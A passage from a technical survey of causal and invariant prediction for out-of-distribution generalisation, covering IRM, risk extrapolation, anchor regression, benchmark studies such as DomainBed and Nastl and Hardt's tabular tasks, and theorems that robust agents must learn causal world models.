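The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment. With squared error, it equals −2·E[(Y − Φ)·Φ]. For Φ = 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, it is 0 at a hospital where s² = 0.25 but 0.96 at one where s² = 1, because smaller predictions would have less error there. For Φ = X₁, it is 0 at both. The only linear functions of X₁ and X₂ with zero penalty at both hospitals are X₁ and the constant 0. The risk term is lower for X₁, whose error is 1 rather than 2.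 Two hospitals that differ only in s² are therefore enough for IRM to find X₁, whereas invariant causal prediction would return no variables.

IRM also still works when the noise in Y varies between environments, because it requires only the average of Y given Φ to match across them. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ in that case, since the residual variance changes. In simulations with ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, some of which had hidden confounders or scrambled features.

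The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits with the same structure as the example (shape → label → colour). Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green according to its label, but swapped the colours for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape during training, but a rule based on colour is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

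| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM gave up some training accuracy but came within about six points of the test accuracy of a model that never saw colour. The penalty can therefore work in a neural network, though this task had only one misleading feature, and its reliability visibly varied between the training environments. The result was also hard to reproduce. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a reproduction on GitHub, reached over 60% test accuracy only after extensive tuning and many tricks, and training remained unstable across random seeds. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output and stayed at 50% accuracy, much like the constant 0 in the linear example. *Out-of-distribution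 Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, reports that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the misleading feature correlates strongly with the label.

Even in theory, IRM offers little benefit on many ordinary tasks. Predicting human annotations is a causal task, so P(Y | X) is often already stable across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this is why ERM works so well in supervised learning.

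### Equalising the errors

Another sign that a model relies on something unstable is that its error differs between environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turn this into a training objective. Their simpler version, V-REx, takes the same inputs as IRM and minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m),

where m is the number of training environments. In the example, the errors at s² = 0.25 and s² = 1 are equal only if X₂ has no weight, so a large enough β pushes the solution towards X₁.

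The other version, MM-REx, shows why they call the method extrapolation. Standard robust optimisation minimises the largest training error, which is the same as guarding against every mixture of the training environments. For these two hospitals it gives 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂, the best predictor for s² = 1. MM-REx also allows negative weights, as long as all the weights add up to 1. With a lower limit of −4, its objective for the two hospitals is

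5 · R(s² = 1) − 4 · R(s² = 0.25).

The error is linear in s², so this equals the error at s² = 5 × 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 4. The solution is 0.8·X₁ + 0.2·X₂, the best predictor for a hospital with s² = 4, which is noisier than any in the training data.

Risk extrapolation can also help when P(Y | X) is the same in every environment and only P(X) changes, a case in which Krueger and colleagues expect no benefit from IRM. If a model fits common inputs well and rare ones badly, its error differs between environments with different mixes of inputs, and risk extrapolation penalises that difference.

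The method fails when some environments are inherently harder to predict than others. Suppose ε has variance 2 at the hospital where s² = 0.25, and variance 1 at the one where s² = 1. The causal predictor, X₁, then has errors of 2 and 1, while 0.46·X₁ + 0.54·X₂ has an error of about 0.5 at both. A heavy variance penalty would select the second predictor, even though it relies on an effect of Y. If s² rose to 4 at the second hospital, that predictor's error there would be about 1.4, against 1 for X₁. IRM's penalty for X₁ would still be zero. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) later supplied theory that V-REx had lacked, for a slightly different penalty based on the square root of the variance.

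### Too few environments and too flexible a network

Two hospitals are enough in the example because only one feature is unreliable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse the case of several unreliable features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their model has a label y of +1 or −1, invariant features whose relationship to y never changes, and dₑ environmental features whose averages are y times a vector that differs between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the invariant predictor only if there are more than dₑ training environments.

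For example, suppose two environmental features, each with variance 1, have averages (2y, y) in the first environment and (y, 2y) in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3y in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, which satisfies IRM's constraint. The sum also carries information about the label, so a solution that includes it has lower training error and does better on IRM's objective. In a new environment with averages (−2y, −y), however, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment would have ruled out the sum, unless its two averages also added up to 3y.

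Images may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets include thousands of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for the linear case also requires more environments as the dimension grows, though two were often enough in their experiments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant but isn't. They draw a large ball around the typical values of the environmental features in each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. Almost all the training data fall inside, so its IRM penalty is nearly the same as that of a predictor that always uses only the invariant features. With 100 environmental features and one natural choice of radius, the two predictors differ on at most four training examples in a million. A sufficiently different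 test environment lies almost entirely outside the balls, where the constructed predictor behaves like ERM and is wrong nearly all the time if the correlations between the environmental features and the label have reversed strongly enough.

This result proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective, so a low IRM penalty does not guarantee good predictions far from the training data, where IRM was supposed to help. It does not show that training a network would find such a predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and several similar objectives. Hidden confounding also causes errors in the same family of methods. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation of a reversed trend, IRM, V-REx and robust optimisation make the same mistake as pooled regression.

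*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) adds constraints to address the opposite fault, that a model can pass an invariance test while leaving out some of the causes. If the training hospitals differ only in s², predicting 0 for everyone gives an error of 2 at every one of them. At a new hospital where X₁ has variance 9, that error rises to 10, while using X₁ as the prediction still gives an error of 1.

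Salaudeen and Koyejo's method trains two representations, Φ for the causes of Y and Ψ for its effects. Together they must predict Y as well as the full input does, Φ must satisfy the IRM penalty, and Φ and Ψ must be independent given Y. Two causes of Y generally become dependent once Y is known, so the last condition discourages the method from putting one cause in Φ and another in Ψ. Salaudeen and Koyejo report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and better accuracy in the worst environment. Their guarantee assumes that the causes influence the effects only through Y, and they note that the method can confuse causes with effects if the effects are also stable in training.

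*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a variant of IRM that uses auxiliary information about each example to divide the data into environments while it learns the invariant features, so the user doesn't have to supply the environments.

### A dial between ordinary and causal regression

Anchor regression lets the user choose how much protection to buy. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, add one input to an ordinary linear regression: an anchor A, such as the hospital or the experimental batch, which may affect the other variables but which none of them affects. Let R = Y − b·X be the prediction error for coefficients b, and R_A the part of it that a linear regression on A can predict. The method chooses b to minimise

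E[(R − R_A)²] + γ · E[R_A²].

Anchor regression is ordinary least squares at γ = 1, and at γ = 0 it leaves out all variation that comes from the anchor A. As γ grows, it penalises error that depends on A more heavily. In the limit it becomes instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if A affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the hidden confounders.

Suppose s² is 0.25 at two equally large hospitals, but one hospital's machine reads 0.87 too high and the other's reads 0.87 too low. The weight on X₂ is then 1/(1.25 + 0.75γ), and the remaining weight is on X₁.

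| γ | Predictor | Error if the machine is accurate | Error if it is off by 1.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.8·X₁ + 0.2·X₂ | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| ∞ | X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a size set by γ. Here γ = 5 covers shifts of up to 1.94, which is √5 times those in the training data, and no linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error over that range. The causal predictor becomes more accurate only once the machine is off by about 3.

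The user therefore has to guess how strong future shifts will be. The guarantee also assumes a linear model and covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data. It would not cover a machine that became noisier without being miscalibrated.

An anchor may also act on Y or on a hidden confounder. The method then no longer identifies causal coefficients, but its guarantee against shifts of the same kind still holds. In a simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues where a hidden confounder shifted, the true causal coefficient predicted worse than ordinary least squares at every strength of shift, because the least-squares coefficient partly captured the confounder's influence on Y.

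### Effects that nobody changes

The minimax result allows interventions on every feature. If some effects of Y are never intervened on, a predictor can use them too. For example, suppose a symptom X₃ follows X₃ := Y + noise of variance 1 in every hospital. The predictor 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₃ then has an error of 0.5 in all of them, half that of the causal predictor.

In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) develop this idea for cases where people react to a predictor. An insurer might find that both a car's colour and its safety features predict claims. If customers can see how the price depends on each, some will choose another colour, which changes the prediction but not the risk, whereas adding safety features changes both. Predicting from causes alone removes the incentive to change features that don't affect risk, but it may leave out useful information.

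Their alternative is the stable blanket, an invariant set that keeps as much information about Y as possible. It leaves out the effects of Y that people can intervene on and everything downstream of those effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for any intervention, no predictor that avoids these excluded variables has a lower error. For two common types of customer goal, the stable blanket is never worse for the insurer than the causes alone. Under further conditions it has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors, and they give counterexamples where those conditions fail. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) likewise finds that using every stable feature is not always the most robust choice. Its method estimates the worst-case error of each stable subset and picks the subset with the smallest error.

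All of this requires knowing which effects of the target a change of environment cannot directly alter. If the hospital wrongly assumes that X₃ is one of them and the noise variance of X₃ rises to 4, the error of 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₃ rises to 1.25, and X₁ alone would have been the better choice.

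## Tests of whether causal predictors transfer better

The minimax result covers arbitrary changes to the features. Hospitals, states and schools may differ from one another much less than that, so researchers need experiments to find out whether causal predictors do better in them. In most tests since 2020, ordinary training on all available features did at least as well. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the theory's assumptions, the choice of features or the test data.

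### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains, or environments, and predicting in a new one. Earlier results were hard to compare because papers had used different networks, data sets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, that gave fourteen algorithms, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, the same tuning budget and, on all but the digit images, the same pretrained network. They used seven image data sets, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, and held out each domain in turn for testing. They trained 58,000 models in total.

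No algorithm beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. On four standard benchmarks, well-tuned ERM averaged 81.9%, compared with an average of 81.6% for the best previously published result on each. ERM did better partly because it used a larger network than some earlier work had. Many of the competing algorithms could match ERM by setting their penalties to zero.

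Tuning is also a problem, because a learner has no data from the new domain to tune on. On Colored MNIST, IRM is less accurate than ERM in the training environments, so anyone who tuned its penalty on held-out training images would set it to zero. Tuning on the test domain avoids this, and raised even ERM's average accuracy by 2.3 points, but it requires data that the learner isn't supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

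Newer methods score much higher on these benchmarks, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that the gains may come from stronger pretrained networks rather than better methods.

DomainBed tested algorithms that are meant to find stable features. When IRM fails to beat ERM on photographs, either it did not find those features or they did not help. Researchers cannot check which, because they cannot list the pixels that are causal. With tabular data, they can pick the causal features by hand and test whether they help.

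### Sixteen tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, then sorted each task's features by their likely relationship to the target. In one task, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups.

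| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | The four above, plus obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and use of health care |
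| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured. The strict rule for causal features often left very few features. In two hospital tasks, it kept 5 of 7,491.

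For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and a range of methods designed for robustness or domain generalisation. They tuned each method with 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main comparison used 42,000 models.

Models using all the features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new domain in all 16 tasks. Models using the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those using the causal features in every task. The differences were sometimes small, as in the diabetes task, where all the accuracies in the new domain were around 83% and within about one percentage point of one another.

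A predictor can be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy when it moves to a new setting. Nastl and Hardt call this loss the shift gap. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the gap was significantly smaller for models using all features than for models using only causal features. Causal features had the smaller gap only in predicting hospital mortality, because the model gave everyone the more common label. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

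Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal. Models using only these features predicted no better in the training domains than always guessing the most common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it may be less surprising than it looks, because a feature improves accuracy only when it changes which label is more likely. Suppose 10% of people have a disease and each of two symptoms alone raises the probability to 30%. A model that uses only one symptom still predicts "healthy" for everyone. If the symptoms are independent given the disease status, a person with both has a 62% chance of being ill, so a model that uses both predicts "ill" for that person.

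Methods that look for causes or invariance automatically did no better:

- Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of these methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Their accuracy usually fell between the levels that standard models reached with the causal and the arguably causal features. They may have found something like those features, or they may simply have been weak predictors.
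- Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences and takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, did so in 4 of 14. In one of these it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better there left out the skill the question tested, which is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

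They say their results do not contradict the theory. The minimax result assumes that the features include all the direct causes of the target and that the mechanism for the target never changes, and they argue that ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet these conditions. They add that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less in California. In their simulations, causal features predict best only after a strong shift. They argue that it is up to advocates of causal methods to produce real data sets where these methods succeed.

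The comparison is stronger evidence against strict causal selection than against causal prediction in general. A rule that admits only near-certain causes will exclude many real ones, and the minimax result does not apply to a model that lacks some of the causes. The arguably causal features should come closer to a complete set, and their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. Even so, they gave no advantage in the new domain, where the causal view implies they should.

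### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the target changes between domains. They looked at three tasks where causal features had done especially badly: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features whose relationships changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many features with neither label had relationships that changed little or not at all. A model with all the features could therefore use stable information that the causal models lacked.

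Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features or unmeasured confounders affected those features. A third possibility is that the features are genuine causes, since the relationship between a single cause and the target can be unstable because the other causes may change. In the drug example, survival among patients who took the drug differed between two towns, although the drug worked the same way in both.

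To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = a·x + s·bᵀr + noise of variance 1,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s controls their relationship with y. All the training data have s = 1. When the test data also had s = 1, a linear regression on all the features beat one on x alone. When s was −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y, the regression on x alone won.

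A short calculation shows how large the change must be. If r is uncorrelated with x and the term bᵀr has variance B, the expected squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·B  and  x alone: 1 + s²·B.

The two errors are equal at s = ½, so using the non-causal features increases the error once their relationship with the target has lost more than half its strength, even if it hasn't reversed. At s = −1, with B = 1, the error is 5 with those features and 2 without them.

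This reply shows that Nastl and Hardt did not test the theory under its own assumptions, as they had already said, but it does not supply a better way to choose features. The simulation favours the causal feature because its designers kept that feature's relationship to the target fixed and changed the other feature's, whereas in the real data the reverse often happened. Users cannot tell whether the causal features will be the stable ones without labelled data from the new domain, and if they have that data, they can select features by measured stability, whether or not those features are causal.

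### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute both the strength of ERM and the value of non-causal features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. Their simulated example, where pooling the environments reverses the trend inside each of them, is a case of Simpson's paradox. The following numbers reproduce the pattern. Let

X := U + ν,  Y := X − 2U + ε,

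where both noise terms have variance 1. The hidden confounder U is −3 for everyone at one hospital and 3 for everyone at another. Inside each hospital, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. But the hospital with the higher average X has the lower average Y, so a regression on the pooled data has a slope of −0.8.

Now consider a third hospital, where U is 6.

| Predictor | Error at the first two hospitals | Error at the third |
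|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, −0.8·X | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Causal effect alone, X | 37 | 145 |
| X − 2M, where M is the hospital's average X | 1 | 1 |

The pooled slope is a wrong estimate of X's effect, but it predicts far better than the true effect because X also carries information about U. In this example, U can be calculated exactly from the hospital's average X, so adding that average to the model removes the problem. This requires only the inputs of the third hospital's patients, not their labels.

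Reddy and colleagues then ask more generally what makes predictions informative. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity once C is known. Let Φ be the features that a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. They show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)].

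The first term, called conditional informativeness, is the information the features give about the target within each environment. The second is information in the features that the prediction does not use. The brackets contain the shifts, meaning how much the features and the target differ between environments and how much each still differs once the other is known. Both brackets equal I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | E), the information the features give about the target in pooled data minus the information they give within an environment.

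The central theorem of Reddy and colleagues covers cases where X causes Y or Y causes X, and a confounder that affects both shifts between environments. According to them, the shift terms then cancel, leaving only the first two. In such cases, a learner should model the relationship specific to each environment instead of looking for one that holds everywhere.

The cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose U is 0 for everyone in one environment and 1 for everyone in another, with X := U and Y := X·U. In pooled data, X predicts Y perfectly and provides one bit of information if the environments are equally large. Within each environment, X and Y are constant, so conditional informativeness is zero and the predictions would be worthless according to the shortened formula. The full formula is still correct, and it is still true that learners can benefit from knowing which environment they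 are in.

Their account of proxies is more persuasive. A proxy is an observed variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. In the drug example, the symptom that only resistant patients show is a proxy for resistance. The symptom affects survival only through the doctors' decisions to prescribe. The table compares a town where a quarter of patients are resistant with one where half are.

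| Patients who took the drug | Survival in the first town | Survival in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 90% |
| With the symptom | 100% | 100% |
| Without the symptom | 2% | 5% |

Recording the symptom makes the relationship between treatment and survival almost the same in both towns. A proxy can therefore improve stability without being a direct cause of the target, and adding more features increases the chance of including a good proxy. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, prediction error fell as they added proxies.

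For real data, they tested five methods on tasks from the same benchmark, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table gives average accuracy in the new domain.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network with ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, a robust optimisation method | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
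| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal features raised accuracy for every method, by about seven points for boosted trees. Adding the remaining features made little difference, and slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from leaving out plausible causes. The scores for IRM and V-REx are low partly because of tuning, since each figure averages five random settings. *When Shifts Happen*, the version that Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, gives a second set of results, with 80.9% for the neural network, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

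The evidence that hidden confounding causes the pattern in real data is weak. Reddy and colleagues infer it from finding all four kinds of shift in eight data sets, but three of the four can arise when only the causes of the target change. The fourth, concept shift, could also come from a direct change in the target's mechanism, such as different rules for food stamps in different states. Their estimates of concept shift are not credible, because they are close to 2 in seven of the eight data sets, and the mutual information between a yes-or-no outcome and anything else cannot exceed one bit. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, but its suggestions are only hypotheses.

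Their advice to record proxies is still usable as long as the confounder keeps affecting the data in the same way. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) warns that boosted trees can fit patterns created by hidden confounding and lose accuracy when the structure of that confounding changes. It proposes a loss function that slows learning along the directions in which the inputs vary most, because a confounder that affects many features should have the most influence there. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a stronger form of invariance that allows generalisation under hidden confounding even when the data do not determine the causal function. Both methods attempt to model confounding, whereas Nastl and Hardt's causal selections did not account for it.

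### Benchmarks where shortcuts keep working

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks were unlikely to reveal a causal advantage. When researchers plot many models' accuracy in the training domains against their accuracy in a new domain, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, suggests that whatever improves accuracy in the training domains also improves it elsewhere. A harmful shortcut should instead raise accuracy in training and lower it in the new domain, as giving more weight to the non-causal features does in Machlanski and colleagues' simulation with s = −1.

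In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo described the kind of test needed, in which the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on such correlations, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Salaudeen and colleagues consider most of the leading data sets they examined unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts, because those data sets still had accuracy on the line.

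A benchmark without harmful shortcuts cannot distinguish a method that ignores shortcuts from one that exploits them, so DomainBed's results are weak evidence about what IRM would do when a correlation reverses. But data sets chosen because their correlations reverse cannot show how often reversals occur in practice. If most users face changes like those in the standard benchmarks, ERM is the right choice for them.

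Later work suggests that harmful shortcuts are more common than average scores imply. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several benchmarks and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a large subset of test examples on which the models with the highest accuracy in training did worst. The table shows the largest subsets in which the correlation between accuracy in training and accuracy on the subset was −0.3 or lower.

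| Task | What differs in the test data | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays | Hospital system | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Demographic group | 25,000 of 52,823 |
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 |
| Recognising animals in camera-trap photographs | Location | 1,500 of 6,122 |
| Recognising objects | Sketches in place of photographs and paintings | 250 of 3,929 |

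In the X-ray task, the correlation was 0.86 across all the test images but −0.60 in the subset. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. In the wildlife task, the selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or to come from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training images.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models that were not used to select them, which guards against the risk that an optimiser choosing among thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest examples had almost none, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The method needs labelled test data and results from many models, so it discovers failures after the fact. A negative correlation also does not prove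 that a causal predictor would do better on those examples.

### Data where correlations reverse

Colored MNIST has the required reversal by design. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this correlation shift and distinguishes it from diversity shift, where a new domain contains features absent from the training data, such as a new drawing style. Most image benchmarks emphasise diversity shift. According to *Spawrious* (2023), a satellite-image benchmark in the widely used WILDS collection tests models on photographs from later years but does not reverse the correlations in the training data. Waterbirds, a popular test of whether a model relies on an image's background, has a misleading correlation but no new test domain.

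Medicine offers more natural cases. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model can miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt suggest two other cases, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical records system. In one well-known set of pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often than others, apparently because hospitals treated them more intensively. At home, without that treatment, asthma should be a sign of higher risk. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend searching for similar natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

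In these cases, someone who knows how the data arose can predict which correlation will fail before seeing any data from the new setting. This is narrower than the claim that causal features generally transfer better, but people can act on it. For example, a hospital can leave chest tubes out of a diagnostic model without identifying every cause of a collapsed lung.

Algorithms have more trouble finding such shortcuts by themselves. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Domain generalisation methods did better, but were still far less accurate than ERM trained on the same data without the artificial correlation.

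## Whether an agent that generalises must have learned a causal model

In most of the tests in the previous section, ordinary training matched or beat methods designed to find causes. But a model can also acquire causal knowledge through ordinary training. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have acquired such knowledge if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment.

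An earlier result, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, is often said to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and a controller that does the same thing in every state would fit that description.

### Regret, local interventions and unmediated decisions

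The agent observes some variables, or none, and makes a decision D. It then receives a utility U that depends on D and on the state of the environment. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into decisions. Regret is the utility it loses by not using the best policy for the environment it is in:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

Low regret everywhere is a stricter standard than a small worst-case error. The causal predictor X₁ from the earlier hospital example has the smallest worst-case error. But if utility is the negative of the error, its regret is 0.8 at the hospital with the more precise machine, so the theorems don't apply to it.

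A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because defining other kinds may require knowing the causal graph. For example, making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities.

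A decision task is unmediated if the decision does not affect anything in the environment that affects the utility. Labelling an X-ray is unmediated, because the label doesn't change the patient's lungs, but steering a car is not. The theorems also assume that no single policy is best under every distribution, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn about its environment.

### The three theorems

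Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables that the agent never observes. One exception is a variable that affects only the spread of another variable when the utility depends only on that other variable's average.

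Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, an observer can recover each probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ) with an error of at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy after any soft intervention, and small errors in the model lead to proportionately small regret. The same model can be used to find the best policy for any other utility function over the same variables. An agent that can adapt to every shift while pursuing one objective therefore has the information it needs to pursue others.

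### Reading a causal model off an agent's guesses

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and an agent has to guess Y without seeing either variable. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A tester can intervene on X and Y and tells the agent about each intervention. The tester can observe only the agent's guesses.

The tester sets X to 1, and the agent guesses that Y is 1. So Y = 1 is more likely than not, but the guess does not show how much more likely. To find out, the tester makes the guess less attractive by forcing Y to 0 with probability 1 − p and leaving Y alone with probability p. Now

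P(Y = 1) = p · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)),

and an optimal agent guesses 1 only if this is above ½. If the agent switches from 0 to 1 as p rises past 0.625, then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

Next, the tester sets X to 0. The agent guesses 0, so this time the tester forces Y to 1 with probability 1 − p. The agent switches its guess at p = 0.625, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.2. Setting X changes the distribution of Y, so X causes Y. If Y caused X instead, P(Y = 1) would be the same whether the tester set X to 0 or 1.

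Finally, the tester leaves X alone and again forces Y to 0 with probability 1 − p. The agent's guess switches when p is about 0.81, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.62. This must equal 0.8 · P(X = 1) + 0.2 · P(X = 0), so P(X = 1) is 0.7. The tester now has the whole causal model, although the agent only ever guessed Y.

The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent must account for every link in the chain to keep control of the utility when any of these variables may change.

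In this example, regret makes the tester's estimates less precise. If regret can be as high as 0.05, the agent might switch a little too early or too late, so a switch at 0.625 places P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) between 0.76 and 0.84, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.16 and 0.24. These ranges are far apart, so the tester can still be certain of the arrow from X to Y. If X only raised the probability that Y = 1 from 0.78 to 0.8, the ranges would overlap and the tester would have to leave the arrow out.

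Richens and Everitt tried this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow in one direction or the other. They limited the agent's regret to a fraction of the difference between the two decisions' expected utilities before any shift. The agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within that limit. With a limit of 30%, the procedure found the arrow's direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors in the estimated probabilities also grew with regret, but apparently less than proportionately.

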